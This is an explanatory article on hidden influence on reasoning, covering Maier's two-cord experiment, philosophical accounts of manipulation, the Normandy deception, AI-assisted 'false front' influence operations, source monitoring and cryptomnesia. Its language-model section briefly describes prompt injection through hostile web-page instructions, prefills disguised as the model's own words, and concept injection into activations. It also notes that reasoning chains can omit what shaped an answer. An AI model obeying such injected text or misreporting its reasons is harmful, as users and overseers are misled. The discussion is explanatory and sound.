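# Hidden influence on reasoning: how outsiders can shape an agent's conclusions, and how to detect it

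## What it means to be influenced without knowing it

Hidden influence on reasoning occurs when an outside party affects someone's conclusion and that person is unaware of some part of what happened. The person may have missed a hint, or may have read a recommendation without knowing that somebody paid for it. Psychologists have produced such effects in the laboratory since at least the 1930s. The topic now extends to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they also reach conclusions and give reasons for them, and engineers can interfere with them in ways that nobody could try on a human being.

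### Maier's two cords

The classic demonstration is the two-cord problem, which the psychologist Norman Maier reported in *Reasoning in Humans* (1931). Two cords hung from the ceiling of a large room, one near a wall and one in the middle, and the task was to tie their ends together. The cords were too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other. People could use anything in the room, including poles, clamps, pliers, extension cords and chairs. They found three solutions fairly easily: anchor one cord partway across with a chair, lengthen a cord, or pull one in with a pole. Each time someone found one of these, Maier told them to do it a different way. He was interested in a fourth solution, which was to tie a weight to the middle cord, swing it like a pendulum, and catch it while holding the other cord.

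Of 61 students, 24 found the pendulum without help. Maier gave the other 37 a first hint, after about ten minutes at the earliest. He walked to the window and set the middle cord slightly in motion as he passed, as if by accident. If a student still hadn't found the solution a few minutes later, he handed over a pair of pliers, said the problem could be solved with that one object, and later swayed the cord again. With these hints, another 23 students found the pendulum, on average 42 seconds after the last hint, and 19 of them needed only the swaying cord. The remaining 14 did not find it.

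Maier then asked people where the idea had come from, first in an open question and then in specific ones. Seven of the 23 mentioned the swaying cord. Six of those seven had reached the idea in two steps, first wanting the cord to swing harder or to swing over to them, and only then thinking of a weight. The whole solution had appeared at once to 16 of the 23, and only one of these mentioned the cord. When Maier asked the other 15 directly whether they had seen it move, 11 allowed that he had been near the cord and had perhaps moved it, but said that if this had helped them, they were not aware of it. The other four said they had not seen it sway at all.

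None of this means much unless the swaying cord really helped. Maier gave 55 other people as much time as they wanted, and 80 per cent of those who found the pendulum solution did so in the first ten minutes. At that rate, the 24 people who solved the problem unaided in the hint experiment should have been followed by about six later solvers, but there were 23. This is decent evidence that the cord helped, though Maier compared only people who solved the problem and didn't report how many of those still stuck at ten minutes would have solved it without a hint. Thomas and Lleras (2009) treat the experiment as having no baseline, which overlooks the 55, but they also cite a 1990 study by Landrum in which people who saw the cord swing did not solve the problem significantly more often than people who got no hint.

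In their own experiment, Thomas and Lleras randomly assigned 52 students to swing their arms or stretch them out to the sides during breaks from the problem. They told the students that the study was about exercise breaks and blood oxygen, and had everyone count backwards by threes during the breaks to keep their minds busy. Within 16 minutes, 85 per cent of the swingers had solved the problem, against 62 per cent of the stretchers. Only three students suspected that the exercise was related to the solution, and the difference remained when they were excluded. The difference was barely statistically significant, however, and some of it may have arisen because stretching got in the way, since 72 per cent of another 18 people who stood still during the breaks solved the problem. The evidence is therefore somewhat stronger for the general claim that a cue can help people who do not credit it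 than for the effect of Maier's particular cord.

A small side test by Maier suggests that his subjects didn't know what had helped them, rather than that they knew and wouldn't admit it. He twirled a weight on the end of a cord in front of people, and several minutes later swayed the hanging cord. Three people found the pendulum solution, all of them only after the sway. All three said the twirling had helped, and none mentioned the sway. If they had been too proud to admit to a hint, they probably wouldn't have credited the twirling either. Three people is weak evidence, though, and later retellings have made it sound stronger. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of how accurately people can report on their own mental processes, calls the twirling hint useless, but Maier wrote only that "from limited data" it worked far less well.

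A more interesting mistake in their retelling is that they attribute a set of remarks, including "It just dawned on me" and a psychology professor's vision of monkeys swinging from trees, to people who had seen the hint. In Maier's paper, those remarks come from people who solved the problem unaided. The mistake is easy to make because Maier found that solvers who had received the hint but did not mention it described how the idea came to them in accounts "in every respect similar" to those of the unaided solvers.

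### Four things an agent may fail to know

An agent is anything that takes in information, reaches conclusions and can act on them, whether a person or an AI system. A conclusion is whatever the reasoning ends in, such as a belief, a choice or the answer to a puzzle. Maier's solvers were agents, the pendulum was their conclusion, and there were four separate facts about it that they could have missed:

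- **the input**: the cord moved;
- **its effect**: the movement gave them the idea of a pendulum;
- **its source**: Maier moved it, and not a draught;
- **its purpose**: he wanted them to find that solution.

Influence is hidden when an outside party affects an agent's conclusion and the agent is unaware of at least one of the input, its effect, its source or its purpose. The definition is deliberately wide, and it doesn't imply that the influence is bad. Maier's hint was hidden, and it helped people. "Mental contamination", a related idea in psychology, does involve an unwanted result. Wilson and Brekke introduced the term in 1994 for unconscious or uncontrollable processing that leads to judgements, feelings or behaviour the person does not want. *Heuristics and Biases* (2002) gives the example of a partner in a firm who argues against hiring a man and then wonders whether his race swayed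 her. Her case involves no outside party, but she has the same difficulty as Maier's subjects in finding out what influenced her.

People can be unaware of an input to different degrees. *Where Does Eureka Come From?* (Ammalainen and Moroshkina, 2022) describes a scale that the psychologist Edward Bowden used for hints. A person can say what a reportable hint was, may notice an unreportable hint but cannot say what it was, and cannot tell whether an undetectable hint appeared at all. Maier's participants do not fit the scale neatly, because 11 of them could say what the hint might have been once he asked, but that is not the same as having noticed it at the time.

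Of the four facts, the effect determines whether a conclusion seems to be the agent's own. An agent who never noticed the input cannot know its effect, but one who did notice it can still miss the effect. Thomas and Lleras's students knew that they were swinging their arms and who had told them to. They did not know the connection between the swinging and their idea, or the true reason for the exercise, so the idea seemed to be their own.

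An experiment by Nisbett and Wilson shows even more clearly that people can remember what influenced them without connecting it to their answers. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, some chosen to make a particular answer more likely in a later task. A student who had learned "ocean–moon" might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when asked why they had given each answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers.

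Some of those answers were right. If the pairs doubled the rate, roughly half of the students who gave a target word would have given it anyway, and for them "my mother uses Tide" may be true. The experiment shows that the pairs influenced the group and that its members did not notice, but it cannot identify which students gave the target word because of the pairs.

Self-attribution is an agent's judgement that a thought or conclusion came from itself. Introspection is forming judgements about one's own mental or internal states by a route that outsiders lack. Most people assume they are introspecting when they explain how an idea came to them. Confabulation is a sincere but false account of one's own reasons or experiences. The three solvers who credited the twirling weight were probably confabulating. Nisbett and Wilson theorised that when people are asked for their reasons, they mostly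 work out what would plausibly have caused their response, much as an onlooker would.

### Four cases

Everyday influence is usually hidden in some respects and open in others.

| Case | Input | Effect | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot recommends a hotel because the hotel paid for the mention, and nothing on the screen discloses this | Seen | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| A colleague argues for a plan over lunch; months later the listener has forgotten the lunch and thinks of the plan "herself" | Forgotten | Unknown | Forgotten | Forgotten |
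| A shopper passes the same soap poster every morning and buys that soap "because it's good" | Seen | Unknown | Known | Known |
| A patient takes the drug a doctor recommends, unaware that the maker pays the doctor | Seen | Known | Known in part | Unknown |

The hotel guest and the patient know that a recommendation influenced their choice, but they trust it too much because they mistake a paid opinion for a disinterested one. The lunch companion and the shopper do not realize that the colleague's argument or the poster influenced them, so they never consider how much weight to give it. Under this definition, even an openly labelled advertisement like the poster counts as hidden influence if it affects someone who believes it did not.

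Chatbots that carry advertising already exist. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that Google extended advertising to the desktop version of its AI Overviews in May 2025 and that OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. It is less certain how well people would spot an unlabelled advertisement. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested personalised advertisements included in a chatbot's replies, with 179 participants. According to *LLMAdBench* (2026), users in that study often failed to recognise the advertisements and sometimes preferred the replies that did not disclose them. But *Ads that Talk Back* reports that many participants did catch on because the chatbot behaved differently from the ChatGPT they were used to, and a smoother system would give users fewer clues.

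People may not notice that a conversation has changed their minds, even when they remember the conversation. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 study by Goethals and Reckman on busing, the policy of transporting pupils between schools to achieve racial integration. Groups of three high-school students who agreed on the issue discussed it with a fourth, who was secretly working for the experimenters and argued the opposite side. The students' opinions shifted a long way towards his, and most of those who had favoured busing ended up against it. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original opinions, reminding them that they had the earlier answers and would check. The students remembered their old views as much closer to their new ones than they really were, and none reported that the discussion had changed their position. The conversation was still fresh in their minds, but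 they couldn't tell that their opinions had changed because they misremembered what they had thought before.

### Language models

A language model is a program that continues text. Its makers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers called weights until it predicts the next piece of text well. They then train it further to give useful answers. To write a reply, the software splits the text so far into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

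The prompt is the text the model starts from. In a chatbot, it usually contains much more than the user typed, such as standing instructions from the company that runs the service, earlier parts of the conversation, and perhaps a web page the system has just fetched. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. They differ with every text, while the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next.

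Many models also write out a chain of intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it can shape the answer. But it doesn't directly record the model's activations, and it can leave out something in the prompt that affected the answer, just as a student could leave out "ocean–moon". A prefill is text that someone places in the model's turn as if the model had written it. If a developer starts the model's reply with "The second option is safer because", the model will usually supply a reason.

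The four-part definition also applies to these cases. A hostile instruction buried in a web page is visible to the model, but its source and purpose may be unclear. A prefill is also visible, but it appears where the model's own words would, which disguises its source. In concept injection, researchers can add a pattern that represents a concept directly to the model's activations, so there is no inserted text to identify as the source.

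An experimenter can test whether a model is unaware of an influence the way Maier tested people, by asking what led to the conclusion and comparing the reply with what the experimenter knows. The test is imperfect in both cases, because a person may keep quiet out of pride and a model may leave out a cause because of how it was trained. The test doesn't require a view about inner experience, since a model that names the wrong cause for its answer is mistaken about itself whether or not it is conscious. Likewise, words such as "thought" and "reasoning", when applied to a model, refer only to the processing that leads from a prompt to an answer.

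## Persuasion, nudges, manipulation and organised influence campaigns

Hidden influence can be harmless, as Maier's hint was, but people call influence manipulative when they think its means are wrong. Philosophers disagree about what makes those means wrong and whether manipulation has to be hidden.

Writers on manipulation usually contrast it with persuasion and coercion. Suppose the manager of a car dealership wants her staff to work late in summer. She persuades them if she points out that customers shop later on long evenings, or if she offers overtime pay, because they can weigh the argument or the money and still go home. She coerces them if she threatens to sack anyone who leaves. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses this example, then changes it so that the manager makes the threat but has no power to carry it out. This is manipulation because her staff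 know that she is influencing them but are wrong about how.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Three cases help to compare the accounts. The philosopher Anne Barnhill invented the first, in which Janice has booked a holiday in New York and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that she will make her parents sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In the second, an employer enrols all new staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out. In the third, a campaigner for a new bypass tells residents only favourable facts about it.

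The last case comes from Plato's dialogue *Meno*. Socrates asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry how to draw a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy suggests doubling the sides, which gives an area of sixteen square feet instead of eight, and then sides of three feet, which gives nine. Socrates draws four of the original squares in a block and runs a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. The boy works out, by answering Socrates's questions, that each diagonal cuts a square in half and that the tilted square contains four of these halves, each two square feet, for a total of eight.

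Philosophers have proposed at least four conditions for saying that one person, A, manipulates another, B:

- A intentionally influences B's decision-making in a way that B is not aware of. This is the definition that Susser and colleagues give.
- A influences B by a route that bypasses B's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses several versions of this idea.
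- A tries to give B a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of the ideal for such states, as a belief does when it is false or an emotion when it does not suit the situation. Robert Noggle proposed this in 1996, and he meant the ideals that A accepts.
- A wants a certain response from B and picks a means of getting it without caring whether that means shows B any reasons for responding that way. This is the view of Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*.

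The conditions give different answers about whether each case is manipulation.

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Faulty mental state | Not caring about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike's guilt trip | No | Only on a loose reading | No, if Mike thinks the guilt is deserved | Yes |
| Pension default | Only if staff don't realise what it does | Yes, for staff who never think about it | No, if the employer thinks the scheme is good for them | Yes, if the employer chose it only because it works |
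| One-sided campaigner | No, if residents know he is a campaigner | No | Yes, if he thinks the facts he omits matter more | Depends on his motive |
| Socrates and the boy | Probably not | No | No | No |

### Guilt trips

Susser and colleagues deny that Mike, who hides nothing, manipulates Janice, though most people would say he does. If Janice cannot resist the guilt, they would say, Mike has coerced her, and if she can resist it but gives in anyway, she has acted on a bad reason. They compare two groups of friends. One group tempts a woman who ought not to drink with excellent martinis. The other secretly agrees to keep her sober and posts articles about alcohol and weight gain where she will see them. Although the articles are true and she agrees that she shouldn't drink, they think only the second group manipulates her, because it gives her no chance to take its plan into account.

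The reply stretches the meaning of coercion by including strong guilt, since Janice has acceptable alternatives to cancelling. And "she acted on a bad reason" would also describe many victims of manipulation. But Susser and colleagues are right that seeing the pressure makes a difference. Janice can ask whether New York is dangerous or her father is just frightened, while the drinker reading the articles has no reason to ask a similar question about her friends.

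Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a more expensive model by appealing to the buyer's pride, and the buyer sees through it. On this account no manipulation took place, although the salesman did what he would have done to a more gullible customer. Klenk also worries that the account encourages governments to educate victims when they should be regulating manipulators. But Susser and colleagues treat "manipulate" as a word like "deceive", which applies only when the attempt succeeds, and they call the attempt a "manipulative practice". They can therefore still condemn the salesman, just as one can condemn a liar whom nobody believed. This answers most of Klenk's objection, but it doesn't address the case of Mike.

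The idea that manipulation bypasses reason is also hard to apply to Mike. Janice thinks hard about what her father says, whereas a subliminal message would bypass her reason, if such messages worked as well as people imagine. Counting any non-rational influence as a bypass would include Mike, but it would also include someone who dresses up for a job interview. Massimo Renzo's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is more promising. Renzo thinks a manipulator uses the target's ability to respond to reasons and makes it go wrong. This fits Mike well, but it needs a standard for which reasons Janice ought to respond to.

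In Barnhill's story, Mike thinks it is appropriate for Janice to feel extremely guilty. The 1996 version of Noggle's condition therefore implies, surprisingly, that he isn't manipulating her, because he is giving her the emotion he believes she ought to have. Barnhill avoids this result by using standards that don't depend on the manipulator's beliefs, but then somebody has to decide how guilty Janice should feel about a worried mother and father.

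Nagging is even harder for Noggle's account to explain. A teenager can nag his parents for a phone without giving them any false belief or unsuitable feeling. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to cover pressure, arguing that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. This is sometimes true, but parents who buy the phone to get some peace may be making a sensible choice.

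Klenk's condition fits Mike most easily, since he keeps repeating himself because it works. Mike still has a possible defence, because his fear might be a real reason for Janice to stay at home and he might be trying to make her see it. Klenk would have to ask whether Mike would have said the same things even if they had shown her no reason to stay.

### Defaults

A default is one kind of nudge, and putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is another. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term for any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. Defenders of nudges often point out that something has to be at eye level, and that there has to be some rule for staff who never fill in the pension form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of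 Jones, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded underground train, but isn't therefore entitled to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

Susser and colleagues say that a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. They think most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend are in the open and counteract such weaknesses, so an employer who explains the pension default does nothing wrong. They are less sure about a letter in which the state of Minnesota told taxpayers that 90 per cent of Minnesotans pay their taxes. The statement was true, but readers may not have realised what it was for. Elsewhere in the article they say, in some tension with this definition, that hiddenness is strictly the only necessary condition and that exploiting a weakness is just the usual means. Someone who quietly sets a helpful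 default would be a manipulator under the second definition but not the first.

Sunstein doubts that hiddenness can define manipulation, because it is unclear how much has to be in the open. A government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets does not explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues reply that it doesn't need to, because smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there, and people can manage with reliable assumptions of this kind. But suppose the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping smokers would drink instead. The packets would look the same, but the influence would be hidden because smokers would be wrong about its purpose.

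Klenk accepts that many defaults are manipulative. The designer may care a great deal about employees' reasons for saving, but if she chose the default only because it gets more people to save, she did not choose it to show them those reasons. By the same test, parents often manipulate small children and sellers often manipulate buyers. To the objection that this covers too much, Klenk replies that manipulation need not be wrong. That is consistent, but calling something manipulative is then no longer a criticism in itself, as it ordinarily is, and a further theory is needed to identify which manipulation people should object to.

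Noggle's condition probably comes closest to most people's view of defaults. An employer who believes the default pension scheme is good for the staff isn't trying to put them into a faulty state of mind. But if he knows the scheme is poor and makes it the default to earn a commission, relying on staff to take that as a recommendation, he is trying to give them a false belief.

### One-sided arguments and Socrates's questions

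The bypass campaigner says nothing false, and the residents know which side he is on. On the hidden-influence account, he is therefore not manipulating them, though he would be if he pretended to be a resident with no stake in the bypass. Noggle's condition is stricter, because he thinks there are ideals for attention as well as for belief. If the campaigner believes that the noise he leaves out matters more than the shorter journeys he talks about, he is trying to get residents to attend to the wrong things.

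Klenk thinks that whether a campaigner is manipulating people depends on why he argues as he does. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) takes up Moti Gorin's example of a politician who uses rational arguments only because she thinks they will win the election. Klenk thinks she is manipulating her voters. He now calls the fault "indifference" because "carelessness" made people think of someone lazy, and manipulators often plan very carefully. He also no longer thinks manipulation requires an intention. For example, a video site's recommendation system has the function of keeping people watching, and nothing in how it picks the next video depends on whether the viewer has a reason to watch it.

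This implies that two politicians could give the same speech, word for word, and only one of them would be manipulating the audience. Klenk's definition covers what manipulators do and leaves open what it is to be manipulated. The speaker's motive doesn't change how good each argument is, but a speaker who cares only about winning will leave out anything that doesn't help, and listeners who know this can look for what is missing.

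Socrates does well on all four accounts. He gives the boy reasons, and the boy ends up with a true belief. But Socrates also contributes more than he admits. The boy can answer most of his questions with a yes or a number, and Socrates introduces the diagonal, which the boy might never have thought of. He then tells the boy's master, Meno, that the boy has expressed only his own opinions, and takes this as evidence that learning is recollection. The boy has not been told that he is part of a demonstration. So there may be some hidden influence here, in the wide sense that includes influence with an unknown purpose or an underestimated effect.

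It would be strange to call Socrates' questioning manipulation, and the best explanation is that the boy can check the result. Once he sees that a diagonal cuts a square in half, he can count the halves and doesn't have to trust Socrates, so it no longer matters much who thought of the diagonal. Socrates adds that the boy's new opinions are still like a dream and will become knowledge only if someone questions him again, many times and in different ways.

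Some philosophers doubt that any single definition will cover all these cases. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, identifying exactly what people object to in an influence often matters more than agreeing on a definition. In organised campaigns, people usually object to the hiding of who is speaking or why.

### Reflexive control

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a target believes or decides, usually with its source or purpose concealed. Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet mathematician and psychologist who studied conflict in the 1960s, developed a theory of how to do this. He modelled an opponent as having goals, a picture of the situation and a method for reaching a decision from them. If you know all three, you can work out what the opponent will decide. You can also choose the decision you want, find a picture of the situation that would lead the opponent to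 it, and supply that picture for the opponent to reason from. Lefebvre called this reflexive control.

The Allied deception before the Normandy landings of June 1944 is older than the theory but illustrates it well.

1. The Allies started from the decision they wanted. After the landing, the German command should keep its Fifteenth Army near Calais instead of sending it to Normandy.
2. They looked for premises that would lead the Germans to this decision. If the main invasion was going to come from wherever the Allies had massed their strongest force, and that force was in south-east England, then it would cross to Calais, and a landing anywhere else was probably a diversion.
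3. The Germans hardly needed persuading that the main blow would come from the strongest force, so the Allies concentrated on where that force was. They invented an army group in south-east England under General Patton, and backed it up with dummy landing craft, fake radio traffic and reports from double agents.
4. When the troops landed in Normandy, the imaginary army still seemed to be waiting opposite Calais. Three days later a double agent with the code name Garbo told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion. They kept most of the Fifteenth Army where it was for weeks.

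German officers who went back over their reasoning would have found little wrong with it. Their conclusion followed from their premises, and they could have discovered the mistake only by finding out where the report of Patton's army group had come from. The deception would have failed against an opponent who couldn't reason, which counts against the view that manipulation must bypass reason. It is harder to say how much the deception achieved, because German commanders had long expected an attack at Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, and might have kept troops there anyway. But the Allies were reading German messages and could see that the Germans believed the army group existed, which is better evidence than most campaigns have.

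A supplied premise can work even when nobody believes the message, by changing what people think others believe. Klenk quotes a case from Krstić and Saville in which Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promised good treatment to African American soldiers who deserted. The propagandists expected these soldiers to recognise the trick, but hoped that white soldiers would not know that their black comrades had recognised it. Even a white soldier without prejudice could suppose that some of the others were prejudiced and would now expect desertions. According to Krstić and Saville, the distrust grew until the army withdrew the black units.

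### Concealed sources and repetition

Residents who know that the bypass campaigner is campaigning can allow for bias, so a campaign gains a lot by speaking through someone who seems to have no stake. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that both did this with some help from ChatGPT.

The Russian operators appear to have controlled an organisation called the Social Research Center through an invented person named Mia Clark. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It employed local people who seem not to have known they were working for Russians, and much of what it published was their original research. The operation's main aim was to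 damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The employees were therefore subject to hidden influence themselves, even though they knew what they were writing and probably believed it.

The Iranian operators invented journalists instead. They used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to editors, and real news outlets published nearly 100 of them under the false names, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). A reader saw the article and may have known that it affected her opinion, but she took the writer for an ordinary reporter.

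Concealment also makes repetition more useful. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, even in a context that gave them no reason to believe it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read false statements, perhaps in a true-or-false quiz, and judge them again minutes or weeks later. The usual explanation is that the statements feel familiar, and people take familiarity as a sign that somebody has asserted them.

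On this explanation, a false claim should do little harm until people encounter it again. *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?* (Mikell and Powell, 2022) tested whether a false claim also affects belief in what it implies. The study used 24 pairs of statements, each made up of a false premise and its implication. One premise was that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903, which implies, also falsely, that it continued through both world wars. Other premises implied that a true statement was false. About three-quarters of the 400 participants saw some of the premises in a quiz, where a statement is as likely to be false as true.

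These people later gave higher ratings to false statements that a premise supported, and somewhat lower ratings to true statements that a premise contradicted. Familiarity might explain the rise but not the fall, so people seem to have drawn inferences from claims they had no reason to accept. The effect was small. Mikell and Powell estimated it at 0.17 on the scale of their statistical model (95 per cent interval 0.00 to 0.35), compared with 0.53 for people told that the premises were facts. The result was clearer in a second experiment, at 0.38 (0.21 to 0.55). Oddly, their main test in the first experiment showed no illusory truth effect for the premises themselves, though a secondary comparison of each person's earlier and later ratings showed a small one.

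Repetition is often evidence. If five unconnected newspapers report the same thing, it is more likely to be true than if only one does. Someone who secretly controls five outlets can make a claim appear to have five independent sources, which will mislead even careful readers who count sources.

### Reach and change of mind

It is much easier to measure how many people saw a campaign than how many changed their minds because of it. The best-known attempt to measure both concerns the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts on Twitter and other sites before the 2016 US presidential election. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US Election*, Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked survey answers from nearly 1,500 Americans to the posts that had appeared in their Twitter feeds.

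The campaign reached many people, but very unevenly. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and the people who saw most of the posts were strong Republicans, few of whom needed persuading to vote against Hillary Clinton. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing the Russian posts and changes in political attitudes, polarisation or voting.

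The researchers asked people for their opinions earlier in the year and again before the election campaign ended, so they did not have to rely on people's memories of their old opinions, which can be wrong, as they were for the students in the busing experiment. But nobody assigned the posts at random, and a study of this size can miss a small effect. It also covers only Twitter, and leaves out Facebook and the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats and leaked. The study is good evidence that these accounts did not convert large numbers of voters, but weaker evidence about Russian interference as a whole.

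For a long time, the main difficulty for such campaigns was reaching an audience. Michigan Public (2024) quoted Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, as saying that AI helps operators produce more material and translate it better, but doesn't get it in front of people in a way that seems credible. The operations of 2026 dealt with this by relying on other people's credibility. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established media appeared to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

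Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The six-category scale mostly measures how far a campaign has spread from where it began, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone believed the message.

Much of the other evidence comes from the operators themselves, who used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. They said that news outlets had picked up their false stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one. The operators had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Even if their reports were accurate, they would show only that the stories got attention, not that anyone believed them, since a politician may respond to a story in order to deny it.

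*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) likewise concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether they change public opinion. The results from 2016 don't settle whether newer operations do. A stranger's post on Twitter competes with many others and is easy to ignore, whereas an article in a newspaper that someone already trusts may well have more effect. To find out, researchers would need to know what readers thought before they read the article.

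## How a mind comes to count a thought as its own

A reader who picks up an opinion from an invented journalist may later forget the article and keep the opinion. Whether the opinion then seems to be her own depends on how she judges its source. Psychologists have two main theories of such judgements, one about memories and one about actions. According to both, people infer the source of a thought or action from clues, mostly without noticing, and the clues can be wrong.

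### Memories without labels

Source monitoring is the process by which a mind judges where a memory or thought came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the theory in detail, and Johnson and Mitchell summarise it in an encyclopedia article with the same title. The theory starts from the idea that a memory doesn't usually carry a label showing whether a person saw something, heard it from a friend, dreamt it or thought of it herself. She has to infer the source from what the memory contains.

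Take the woman whose colleague argued for a plan over lunch, and who months later thinks of the plan as hers. On this theory, her judgement goes roughly as follows:

1. At lunch she stores some features of the event, such as the colleague's voice, the restaurant and the plan itself. If she is distracted, she stores fewer of them or connects them poorly.
2. Months later the plan comes to mind, together with whichever features she can still recall.
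3. She compares these with what she expects of memories from different sources. Memories of things people saw or heard tend to include more sights, sounds, times and places. Memories of things they imagined tend to include more traces of the mental work that produced them.
4. She usually reaches a verdict at once. If a mistake would be costly, she may check more slowly, by searching for further memories or asking whether the verdict is plausible. Johnson and Mitchell give the example of someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, and then recalls that Frank was out of town.

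By then her memory of the voice and the restaurant may have faded, while she has spent weeks working on the plan, so the clues suggest that the idea was hers. Johnson and Mitchell stress that accurate and inaccurate judgements come from the same process, so she can't tell whether her judgement is accurate from how it feels.

People can also make the opposite mistake and, within minutes, remember their own thoughts as something they heard. People who hear a list of words including "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" often remember hearing "needle", presumably because they thought of it while listening. After hearing a sentence about a man who dropped a delicate glass pitcher, many infer that he broke it and later remember the speaker saying so.

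### Unconscious plagiarism

Cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, is mistaking a memory of someone else's idea for a new idea or for an old one of one's own. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy studied it in a 1989 laboratory experiment. Groups of four students took turns naming examples of a category, such as kinds of bird. Each student then tried to recall only her own examples, and finally to add some that nobody had mentioned. According to a summary by the psychologist Ronald Kellogg, quoted in The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014), 75 per cent of the students plagiarised at least one item when recalling their own examples and 70 per cent did so when adding new ones.

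The error rate per answer was much lower, at about 3 to 9 per cent according to Preston and Wegner's *The Eureka Error*. The two sets of figures are compatible because each student gave many answers. For example, a student who gives 16 answers, each with a 7 per cent chance of being another person's, has a 69 per cent chance of plagiarising at least once.

Some of these errors may not have been sincere. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that Brown and Murphy required people to recall as many items as they had produced. A student who had given four examples and could remember only three might have added one that she suspected was somebody else's. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) reports substantially more plagiarism when people took turns with a computer finding words in puzzles, but that study also required a fixed number of answers.

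Hollins and colleagues let people report as many or as few ideas as they liked. People still included some of their partner's ideas when recalling their own, but they included their own even more often when recalling their partner's. Brown and Murphy could not have found this because they never asked anyone to recall another person's ideas. The result counts against the suspicion that unconscious plagiarism is a form of vanity. Hollins and colleagues had predicted it, reasoning that people recall their own ideas more easily, and that recalling a partner's takes so much effort that little is left for checking where each idea came from.

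Outside circumstances also affect people's tendency to mistake others' responses for their own. In the three experiments in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, this tendency depended on perceptual similarity, distraction and the context in which people tried to remember. Someone who wants a listener to adopt an idea and forget its origin can arrange at least some of these conditions.

### Wegner's theory and the "I Spy" experiment

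The psychologist Daniel Wegner was interested in how people know that they have caused an action. Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation*, compare this with watching one billiard ball strike another. Nobody sees the causing itself, and people infer it from the order and fit of the two movements. In the same way, they argue, a person feels that she has willed an action when three conditions hold:

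- **priority**: a thought about the action comes shortly before it;
- **consistency**: the thought fits the action;
- **exclusivity**: no other cause is apparent.

Wegner and Wheatley give the example of a tree on a windless day. If a man thinks that a certain branch is about to move, and it does, and this happens again, he will begin to feel that he is moving it. He won't feel this if the thought comes after the movement, if a different thing moves, or if he notices a lumberjack pulling the branch. A woman who imagines tipping soup over her boss's head, forgets about it, and then does it days later probably won't feel that she meant to. Wegner and Wheatley guess that for a thought to feel like the cause of an action, it can come at most 3 to 30 seconds earlier, depending on what kind of memory links the two.

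Experimenters tested the role of timing on 51 students. Each student sat opposite a confederate, who posed as another student but secretly worked for the experimenters. Both put their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys from the children's book *I Spy*. After about 30 seconds, the student heard ten seconds of music, during which the pair was supposed to stop the cursor. The student then made a mark on a line running from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the experimenters converted the mark's position to a score from 0 to 100.

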